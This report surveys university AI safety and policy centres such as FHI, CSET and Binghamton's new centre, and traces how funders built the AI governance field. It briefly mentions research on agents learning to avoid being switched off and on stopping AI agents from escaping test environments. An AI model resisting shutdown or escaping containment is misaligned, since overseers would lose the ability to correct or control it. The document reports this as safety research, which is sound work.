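Universities can do much safety research despite these shortages. The six universities that Strauss and colleagues studied wrote more safety papers than the five companies, and a researcher can do much of the work in the table of needs with a few GPUs and an open-weight model. But academics are shut out of research on the internals of the newest models and on how people use them. More GPUs would shorten the queues, but for this research academics mainly need the companies to give them access and let them publish what they find.

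## Which universities have set up centres for AI safety and policy, and how have they fared?

Donors who wanted more AI safety research have often paid a university to set up a centre, although a professor with four GPUs can do such research alone. A centre can hire several researchers at once to work on the same subject, without waiting for each department to decide that the subject is important.

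| Centre | Founded | Host | Early funding | Main output | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | James Martin, £1.3 million for 2006–2012 | Books and papers on humanity's long-term prospects | Closed in April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Cambridge | Shared a £1 million grant with FHI in 2015 | Research on threats to humanity's survival | Active in 2025 |
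| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | Berkeley, computer science | Open Philanthropy | Technical safety research | Active in 2025 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | Georgetown, Walsh School of Foreign Service | Open Philanthropy, $55 million over five years | Policy reports, data and translations | Active in August 2026 |
| Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) | 2019 | Stanford, university-wide | — | Research, and a yearly statistical report on AI | Active in 2025 |
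| Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society | 2019 | Toronto, university-wide | Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman | Research on technology and society | Active in 2025 |
| Institute for AI International Governance | 2020 | Tsinghua | — | Policy research | Active in 2025 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | By 2023 | Oxford Martin School | — | Policy reports | Active in May 2025 |

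Only CHAI works mainly on technical AI safety in the narrow sense. The Stanford and Toronto institutes study AI's effects on society in general, so they are safety centres only in the broad sense. Most of the centres are small. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, and CHAI's technical team is less than half that size.

Open Philanthropy helped fund four of the eight. Its money reached CSER as part of the 2015 grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) attributes that grant to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that was passing on donations from Open Philanthropy and Musk.

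### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began as a three-year project. In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Nick Bostrom used a small part of it to hire three researchers to study the biggest questions about humanity's future. One of the three, Sandberg, wrote the fullest inside history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many of the people involved for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in November 2024.

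At first the institute had to take whatever funding it could get. An EU grant paid for research on the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. Later the reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million for a study of whether insurers' reliance on the same few catastrophe models could cause many of them to fail at once. The researchers produced 40 journal papers and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that they may have written a fair number of these to satisfy grants.

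AI became one of FHI's main subjects around 2011. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk two years earlier, and its chapter on AI grew until it took over the book. FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired technical safety researchers that year and the next. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about machines far more intelligent than people.

The institute's researchers then moved into ordinary computer science, partly to answer AI specialists who doubted that AI safety had any real science in it. *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau, dealt with how to stop a learning system from learning to avoid being switched off. Others at FHI began the project that became AI Impacts. Jan Leike, who worked at FHI, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that companies use to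 train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. The institute can claim only part of the credit, because he did that work after leaving.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says it helped start AI alignment, AI governance and effective altruism, among other fields. Sandberg is more modest, and says that other people did most of the field-building for many of these topics. FHI gave them a place to meet and a respected institutional affiliation. Its former staff now hold senior posts in AI companies, think tanks and governments. Some would surely have reached such posts without FHI, but it's hard to think of another university group of its size with so many former staff in similar positions.

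Money stopped being FHI's main constraint after *Superintelligence* was published. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had together given in the institute's first decade or so. FHI created two-year posts for young researchers and funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. But a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process new hires and then stopped hiring.

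### The quarrel with the philosophers

By this time FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed the faculty meant to stifle the institute's work.

People at FHI had many stories about the bureaucracy. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to pay, but some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the project was never extended.

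The philosophers have said almost nothing in public. Chris Timpson, who became faculty chair in 2018, declined to speak to Ough, and the university sent Ough a short statement saying it had reviewed the best structures for its research and decided to close FHI. Oxford gave a similarly brief answer to the student newspaper Cherwell for its article *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, calling the decision difficult and thanking the researchers for an important contribution.

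The case against FHI comes mostly from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Each of these problems was minor, but someone in the faculty office had to deal with it.

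Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back about a year. Sandberg accepts part of the criticism, writing that the institute didn't invest enough in university politics and kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew.

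The hiring freeze caused most of the harm to the institute. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996 and apologised for it, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would discuss the institute's future only with him, as its director.

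Senior staff considered hiring a chief executive to run the institute, moving it to the physics faculty or to one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university, but none of these plans succeeded. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

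The scandal can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. Nor can the 2022 collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which had promised large sums for effective altruist causes. Either might have made Oxford less willing to rescue the institute, but public evidence doesn't show whether either did.

It is harder to tell whether the faculty was hostile or merely overwhelmed. Its small office had to hire, pay and answer for an organisation bigger than the office itself, whose managers resented the rules. That workload could explain the 308 emails without any malice. It explains the ban on fundraising less well, since new money could have paid for more administrators, although the same office would have had to hire them.

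The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. It also studied big questions, but Ough describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests that the philosophers did not object to every such institute. But FHI was also much harder to administer, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

### A think tank for Washington

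Oxford had little use for the work of Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Georgetown has found the work of its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) useful, because the founders put the center in a school that already trained diplomats and security officials.

Open Philanthropy explained its choice in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the page announcing its $55 million grant of January 2019. It thought American security officials were too concerned with staying ahead of other countries in technology. A country that is far ahead can still have an accident with its own systems, and the race itself can be dangerous, for instance if each side fears that it must use a weapon first or lose it. Open Philanthropy expected governments to make more and more decisions about AI, and wanted officials to get advice from people who understood these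 dangers.

The centre's location and staff mattered because officials would have to trust its advisers, and expertise in AI alone might not have been enough to get a meeting. Georgetown is in Washington, and Campus Technology (2019) reported that the new centre would draw on the university's networks in security policy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. In The Washington Post's *Georgetown Launches Think Tank on Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), he said that technologists often overlook the details of policy, and policymakers those of technology. His founding team included a former CIA specialist in Chinese science, a former Pentagon planner of cyber operations and a former chief judge of the military's appeal court.

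Open Philanthropy listed several ways the grant could go wrong. Nobody knew much about the risks of advanced AI, so it might be too early to give useful advice. The centre might also draw attention to AI and so provoke regulation before anyone knew how to regulate well. Open Philanthropy also relied heavily on Matheny, and said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

He did leave, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, bringing its three grants to about $102 million. By the time CSET announced that its funding had passed $100 million, its director was Dewey Murdick, who had been the founding head of data science. FHI never changed director, and its staff found it very hard to act without Bostrom. A centre that can replace its founder is a safer investment, and CSET had the advantage of starting with a large, experienced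 team.

CSET publishes reports, short presentations of data, translations and a newsletter, a mix that would be unusual for a philosophy faculty. Its staff have included a translation manager and software engineers, and one of its projects is the Emerging Technology Observatory, which counts AI safety papers. An untenured professor would get little credit for translating a foreign government's AI plan, even if many officials read it. CSET's researchers can do such work because the centre judges them as a think tank would.

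It is much less clear whether officials decide anything differently as a result. CSET presented the larger grant as a vote of confidence in its work and its policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's willingness to double its investment is some evidence, but it chose the centre in the first place and had reason to hope it had chosen well. A grant from an initially sceptical funder would be better evidence. In its report for 2023, CSET said it would look for a wider range of funders the following year.

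CSET's audience also wants something different from what its first donor wanted. Open Philanthropy worried about officials who care only about technological superiority, and those officials are still among CSET's readers. In August 2026 a CSET researcher published an article in Barron's about how the Trump administration's AI strategy could affect American competitiveness with China. Such an article may make these officials more willing to listen when the centre warns about accidents, but it may also reinforce the preoccupation that the grant was meant to correct.

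### Binghamton's plan to test AI systems

The new Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at the State University of New York (SUNY) at Binghamton, is supposed to test AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Its funding is $30 million in gifts and $25 million from SUNY, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement (*Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, EIN Presswire). Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, led the donors.

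According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 80 researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, a co-chair of the centre, wants to use formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving things about software) to stop AI agents from escaping closed test environments. That is AI safety even in the narrow sense, while much of the centre's other work is AI safety only in the broad sense.

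Hochul called it the first independent AI research centre at any public university in the United States. CHAI has been at Berkeley, also a public university, since 2016, so the claim depends on an unusually strict definition of "independent".

The money may not be enough for the plan. SUNY's $25 million is capital funding, which normally pays for buildings and equipment, leaving the gifts to cover salaries. If each researcher costs $150,000 a year, eighty would cost $12 million a year, and the $30 million in gifts would run out after two and a half years. If the centre instead invested the gifts and spent 4% of them each year, it would have $1.2 million a year, enough for eight researchers.

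These sums assume that the centre pays for everyone itself. It could reach 80 people much more cheaply if many of them were professors already paid by their departments, or if it won large research grants. But professors with other duties would have less time for testing, and most would still need papers for promotion. Tests that confirm a product works as advertised are hard to publish, even though they are useful to the public.

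Computing power should be less of a problem for the centre than for most academics, because Binghamton is a founding member of Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York's universities shared access to advanced computers. Access to AI models could be a bigger problem. CBS News describes the centre as a way to "police tech companies", but the governor's announcement mentions no power to make companies hand over unreleased models or records of how people use them. Without such a power or a voluntary agreement, the researchers can test only open-weight models and those that companies sell to the public. They could still find serious faults, but only after the public had been exposed to them.

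The centre seems independent of AI companies so far, since neither the named donor nor the state university system sells frontier models. Its independence from its own backers is less certain. Secunda chairs the board of Empire AI, and the governor announced the centre as an example of her state's leadership. A good test would be whether the centre publishes a report that criticises a system used by New York's own agencies, because the announcement lists public services as a particular concern. The state's capital money also came on the condition that Binghamton match its branding more closely to SUNY's name and logo.

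### What a university gives and what it costs

University affiliation mattered to all of these centres. FHI's staff considered leaving Oxford but hesitated because they valued the connection, even though they blamed the university for stifling them. Affiliation probably matters most when a centre is new. In 2005 few people would have funded an independent group to study human extinction, and Sandberg notes that academic funders like subjects with prestige, a track record and an obvious discipline, none of which FHI had. By 2021 FHI's governance team had its own reputation. It left that year to escape the faculty's rules, became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and did well.

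Being in a university also gives a centre access to students. A non-profit can run a fellowship but can't award a doctorate, and FHI's scholarships brought in people from most parts of Oxford who might never have applied to a think tank. Open Philanthropy listed training students and staff for policy jobs among CSET's goals. A centre that trains a few dozen future officials to understand AI may achieve more through them than through its reports, although nobody has measured this.

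People associate universities with academic freedom, but its firmest protection is tenure, which most researchers at donor-funded centres don't have. FHI gave contracts of two or three years and offered to extend only about 30% of them. Sandberg defends this as the only way to take chances on unusual people in a university where it is almost impossible to dismiss anyone. But the short contracts also meant that when the faculty stopped renewing them, no one was left to keep the institute going. FHI's researchers owed their freedom to a protective director and a generous donor, and could lose it when either lost influence.

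Hiring rules were the institute's biggest problem at Oxford. The philosophy faculty had to approve appointments, which made it nearly impossible to recruit a senior scholar from another discipline. The faculty also favoured people with conventional academic careers, which Sandberg says sometimes stopped the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. New staff had to be paid on Oxford's scales, even if a donor was willing to pay more. Pay limits like these could alone determine whom a technical centre can recruit when it competes with AI companies.

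Universities usually take part of a grant as overheads, to pay for buildings and administration. This can be good value if the administrators are quick. FHI's staff had to do much of the administration themselves, and one of its managers sometimes worked 22 hours a day. A donor comparing a university with a non-profit should count that work as well as the official overhead rate.

Much of this depends on which part of the university hosts the centre. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. Georgetown's school of foreign service did not object to policy reports. Oxford had an alternative host in the Martin School, which paid for FHI's early years. It was set up to work across disciplines and wanted its researchers to influence policy. It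 now houses the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which lists 19 publications between September 2023 and May 2025, on subjects such as insurance against AI risks and a scientific panel at the United Nations. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, moved to the Martin School to work on AI governance.

A few cases can't prove that the right host would have saved FHI, and its managers might have quarrelled with any university's administrators. But donors can agree the terms before they pay, including who approves appointments and who may stop the centre from raising money. At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy eventually asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but the university already had the grant by then, and according to FHI's staff the request was poorly received.

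## How have funders and organisers built the field of AI governance?

In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million for a centre at Georgetown. But most of its earlier grants for AI governance had each backed a single scholar with a few assistants, because hardly any institutions worked on the subject.

### Grants to professors

The first money came through a competition in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute invited proposals on keeping AI safe and beneficial. This was the first stage of a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute planned to give away about $6 million and invited proposals for new centres on policy and forecasting as well as research projects.

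Open Philanthropy then began to choose grantees itself. It gave $277,435 over three years, from June 2016, for the economist Robin Hanson to analyse how AI might develop (Open Philanthropy, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*). In December 2016 it gave $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for preliminary work on policy (Open Philanthropy, *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*, 2016). A much larger grant, $1,536,222, went to the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re in May 2017. They planned to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops (Open Philanthropy, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*).

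In July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 to support the research of Allan Dafoe, a political scientist there who was about to spend a year in Oxford. The grant paid for two research assistants, travel, conferences and part of the cost of his move. When Dafoe stayed in England, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £323,646 (about $430,000) for the same research.

The four university grants total about $2.5 million, less than 5% of what Georgetown received. Backing a professor is cheap because the university already provides an office, a library and a reputation. But the work may stop if the professor changes jobs or loses interest. Dafoe changed jobs twice, but by the second time he had built an organisation that could continue without him.

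### Dafoe's list of questions

Dafoe started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and a similar programme at Oxford in 2017. In 2018 the Oxford programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, within the Future of Humanity Institute. By the end of that year GovAI had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates at other universities. It also had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme*.

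A new field needs questions that newcomers can work on, and Dafoe supplied a long list of them. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, described the task as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI for everyone's benefit. He divided the research into three clusters:

- The technical landscape: what AI might be able to do and how soon, what it needs in the way of computing power, and how hard it is to make safe.
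- AI politics: how companies, governments and the public will behave, including whether countries will race each other and how they might stop.
- Ideal governance: what institutions people would create if they were free to design them, and what values those institutions should serve.

To show why this was urgent, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects a breakthrough. With a big push, it could have systems better than any human at tasks such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy in six to 24 months. The laboratory would need to know whether to go ahead and whom to tell, and governments would need to know how to respond without starting a race. He wanted scholars to work out the answers before anyone faced these decisions.

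He named four ways things could go catastrophically wrong. Surveillance and automated lie detection might make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow. A great power might start a war to stop a rival from pulling ahead. Someone might build highly capable systems that did not share human values. Competition might gradually force everyone to give up what they cared about in order to keep up.

Dafoe said he wrote the agenda for people who already gave priority to extreme risks, including many effective altruists. He didn't claim that such risks were the most likely or even the most important. He focused on risks more than opportunities partly because he thought that markets were less likely to deal with risks and that anticipating them was often more urgent. The agenda did include inequality and unemployment, but a scholar who cared mainly about biased hiring software would have found less to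 work on in it.

GovAI's early research reached people outside that community. A report on the malicious use of AI appeared in more than 50 news outlets, and Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy led to an invitation to lecture to policymakers in Washington.

### Out of Oxford

Oxford's bureaucracy was one reason for GovAI to leave the university, but a job offer to Dafoe decided it. In 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI company, offered him a senior post. Oxford said he couldn't hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his university position. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* adds that most of GovAI's members already worked elsewhere, and that its leaders expected much less administration outside the university.

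One reader of the announcement was troubled that Dafoe would remain a co-leader, because GovAI studied the regulation of AI companies and one of those companies would now be paying him. GovAI replied that people would step aside from decisions where they had a clear conflict of interest, and that no single sector would have a majority on its board. It later published a policy on such conflicts. Ben Garfinkel now leads GovAI, and the Oxford Martin School's page *Ben Garfinkel* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher there, so the break with Oxford was not complete.

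GovAI also took longer to become independent than the announcement suggests. According to Open Philanthropy, GovAI received its first large grant after the split through another charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. In its annual report, GovAI (2026) describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. That year it moved its main office from Oxford to London, grew to 40 full-time staff by the end of the year and spent $11.9 million, almost twice as much as in 2024.

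### A grant that might do harm

By 2020 Open Philanthropy had made grants for AI governance and explained the thinking behind them. It wanted to improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But it often couldn't tell which policies would help. Stricter regulation in America and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might leave AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make countries richer and more willing to cooperate, or it might leave them too little time to prepare.

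Open Philanthropy calls this *sign uncertainty*, because the funder doesn't know whether achieving the goal would count as a plus or a minus. Its own example starts with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. The expected value is

(0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 0) = 40 units

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance that it achieves nothing:

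(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units

The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but each expected unit of benefit now costs $50,000. A funder that required at least one unit per $40,000 would make the first grant but not the second. If the possible harm were 200 units instead of 100, with the same 20% chance, the expected value would be zero.

The example also shows why a funder in this position would pay for research. If a study could reveal in advance which grants would do harm, the funder would turn those down, and the expected value would return to 40 units. A perfect study would therefore be worth 20 units, as much as the risky grant itself. Real studies are much less reliable, and a persuasive but wrong study could lead a government to adopt a harmful policy with more confidence.

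Open Philanthropy put its money into four kinds of work:

- Research on how AI may develop and which policy goals would help, such as GovAI's.
- Research and advocacy for goals it already believed in, such as better methods for checking that an advanced system is reliable.
- Field-building, including scholarships and career advice.
- Training and advice for governments and companies, for instance from Georgetown's centre and the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington.

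The second kind required Open Philanthropy to decide what it thought of a policy, and it said it had no definite list of goals because its views were still changing. Field-building only postpones that decision, because the people it trains will eventually have to recommend policies. Still, the caution seems reasonable for 2020, when the most capable AI systems were far weaker than today's and few governments were ready to regulate them.

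The funder has since become more willing to take sides. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who supply most of its money, support policy advocacy and even lobbying, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for government policies detailed enough for officials to debate and carry out. It also asked for rules that AI companies could adopt, such as "red lines" for enlarging a model, and for work on law and international agreements. It still allows for the chance that a project will do harm, and asks applicants to explain how theirs could backfire.

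### Thirty-seven grants

The 2020 statement includes a list of every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance. For each one it gives a rough guess at how much of the money served that purpose. Sorted by type of recipient, the list looks like this:

| Recipient | Grants, 2015–2020 | Over 90% for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 12 | 8 |
| Non-profits and international bodies | 11 | 1 |
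| Think tanks | 9 | 9 |
| Consultancies | 2 | 2 |
| Individuals, including scholarships | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 22 |

The emphasis moved towards Washington. The first of nine think-tank grants came in 2017, for the former navy secretary Richard Danzig at the Center for a New American Security, and six came in 2020. The non-profits mostly received general grants that only partly supported governance work, including four to the Future of Life Institute and three to 80,000 Hours.

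Counting the grants doesn't show how much they differed in size. OpenAI received $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy guessed that between 35% and 90% of it went to governance. Even the low estimate, $10.5 million, is about four times the total of the four professors' grants. The largest university grant went to Georgetown, for a centre that works much like a think tank. By 2020, therefore, most of the money was going to organisations that hoped to influence policy directly, and relatively little to ordinary academic research.

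Open Philanthropy increased its support for GovAI, a successful grantee. It gave GovAI $450,000 in 2020 and, in December 2021, $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training newcomers. In February 2025 it gave $2,995,207 in general support, which GovAI could spend as it chose, and $441,613 for field-building. The ten grants to GovAI that Open Philanthropy lists up to that month total about $13 million, three quarters of it given since the start of 2023.

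Other donors have also funded GovAI, but have given less. According to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy had supplied about four fifths of that total. GovAI now also thanks Longview Philanthropy and many small donors, but doesn't say how much each gave. The two grants of February 2025 would have covered less than a third of GovAI's spending that year.

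### More money, and some new funders

Funding has since grown sharply. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures cover technical safety, security and field-building, but don't show how much went to AI governance.

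The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares the main funders. Its figures are rough and cover AI safety as a whole, and they include some money twice because some funders give to others.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
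| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | — |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | $4 million | Coefficient Giving, among others |

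On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the money in 2025 and is forecast to supply a little over half in 2026. Longview's figure is an extrapolation from the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is an estimate based on its announcements.

Three of the funders in the table made no such grants in 2025. Only the OpenAI Foundation is a large new source of money, since Lightcone Commons and BlueDot partly redistribute money from established donors. The foundation's priorities include the safety of AI models and their effect on young people, but its wealth depends on OpenAI, so it may be reluctant to fund research on how to regulate the company.

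Longview also runs a fund that smaller donors can give to. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says the fund made six grants in 2025, some of them to train future officials and to bring people together to discuss AI and arms control.

More money may be coming from shareholders in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next large increase in funding depended on two companies listing on the stock market. According to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), one of them, Anthropic, has since listed.

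A separate group of foundations funds AI governance in the broad sense. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists 17 funding partners and 60 organisations in 27 countries. More than half of its grantees and fellows are social and environmental justice groups, and their work includes suing over harmful uses of AI and exposing the market power of large technology companies. None of the funders in the table is known mainly for this kind of work, so a map of the field based on Coefficient Giving's grants will miss much of what European campaigners would call AI governance.

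Coefficient Giving has also changed how it looks for projects. In its 2026 call for proposals, it usually offered new grantees between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, and it preferred researchers at established institutions. It then decided to spend more staff time identifying gaps itself. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), which looks for people willing to found new AI safety organisations. It now has more money than existing organisations can easily absorb.

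### Who does what

Non-profits now do most of the work that Dafoe's group once did almost alone. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) specialises in legal research and advice to governments, and its *Annual Report 2025* says that its core staff grew from 20 to 28 during the year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) concentrates on Washington. It says it published eight major reports in 2025 and briefed officials on subjects such as chip smuggling and data-centre security (IAPS, 2025). Older think tanks, including RAND and the Center for a New American Security, have added AI programmes to their work on defence.

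AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but officials can't tell from a test score how worried to be. One example of AI governance research is a 2025 study in which Luca Righetti of GovAI tried to turn such scores into an estimate of harm. He assumed that AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The reviewers' own forecasts were similar on average but very uncertain, so the study is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

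The same organisations train people. GovAI had between 74 and 81 fellows in 2025 (its report gives both numbers). It also offers longer visiting posts to people who want to stay in research. IAPS had 29 places and over 5,600 applicants. Applications to LawAI's fellowship rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, according to LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Governments often get advice from these researchers too. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how they can fulfil them. Markus Anderljung of GovAI helped draft the code as a vice-chair, and LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, advised the EU's AI Office on legal questions. GovAI also advises companies on their safety frameworks, in which each company sets out the risks it considers unacceptable and how it will avoid them. It plans to study how those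 frameworks can meet new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU. GovAI therefore helps write the rules and helps companies follow them. This is efficient when few people understand the subject, but it gives one organisation a good deal of influence over what counts as compliance.

Governments, companies and other non-profits hire people from these programmes. Someone might spend three months on a fellowship and a year as a visiting researcher at GovAI, with part of that year on loan to a British ministry, and then move to the UK AI Security Institute. Jade Leung, a project manager at GovAI in 2018, is now the institute's chief technology officer and advises the prime minister on AI. Other alumni have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and the US Senate.

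The UK institute also funds research through its Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the project in February 2026, which brought the fund to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The project mainly funds technical research but also welcomes economists and game theorists.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs similar people, but GovAI does not list it among the employers of its recent graduates. This may be only because GovAI trained people mainly in Britain until October 2025, when it held its first fellowship in Washington. IAPS has studied how hiring rules and talent shortages hold back AI security work across the US government, so training more candidates may not be enough to fill the posts.

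### The nuclear precedent

Open Philanthropy began its 2020 statement with the Nunn–Lugar programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, which followed a study that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded. In 1991 the Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and over a million people worked at its nuclear facilities. Shortly before the study came out, Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to meet Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed behind afterwards to draft a bill with the senators' aides. Nunn later recalled that building a consensus in the Senate took three or four weeks.

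The organisations that study AI governance hope to work in much the same way. A foundation pays experts to study a danger, someone arranges for them to meet the right officials, and the experts help turn the findings into law. IAPS says that two American bills on computer chips drew on its research, one on verifying where chips are and the other on rewarding whistleblowers. Both bills are much smaller in scope than Nunn–Lugar, and IAPS is describing the influence of its own work.

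Open Philanthropy warned that it cited the case only to show how much good technology policy can do, not to suggest that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. The differences matter for anyone who wants to copy the method. Almost everyone in Washington agreed that a stolen warhead would be a disaster, so there was little doubt that the policy would do good. The weapons already existed, while many of the AI systems that governance researchers worry about do not. Former Soviet states could also accept American money and expertise to dismantle weapons they could no longer afford to guard, whereas AI companies have no such reason to give up products that earn them billions.

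The foundations could also hire people who already understood nuclear weapons in 1991, because American universities and government laboratories had studied them for more than four decades. In AI governance, funders had to help develop the experts first, which is why so much of their money has gone to fellowships and general support. A single report on AI, however good, is therefore unlikely to have the effect that Carter's had.

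Even the nuclear case is weaker evidence for philanthropy than it appears, because Carter recalled that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar plan when he briefed them. The foundations may have improved the law or got it passed sooner, but Congress might well have passed something like it anyway. The programme's results were easy to count in warheads and missiles, whereas AI governance has no comparable measure. Its funders mostly have to judge it by reports published, people placed in jobs and recommendations that governments adopt.

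## How are newcomers recruited and trained, and do the programmes work?

Most of the people whom funders count as placed in jobs followed a similar route, from a student group to an introductory course, then a research fellowship and a first job.

### A reading group and a course

A newcomer will probably join a student club that meets weekly to discuss readings and sometimes runs a workshop or a weekend retreat. Kairos, which split off from the Centre for Effective Altruism, now provides most of the support for university AI safety groups, according to an EA Forum post.

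These clubs cost little to run, but the teaching can be poor. Many organisers are not experts in machine learning, and because they want to recruit people, they may prefer a persuasive argument to a sound one. A student who skims the readings and defers to the discussion leader can leave convinced that AI might cause a catastrophe but unable to answer an obvious objection. It helps to read the texts during the meeting and to ask someone to argue the other side.

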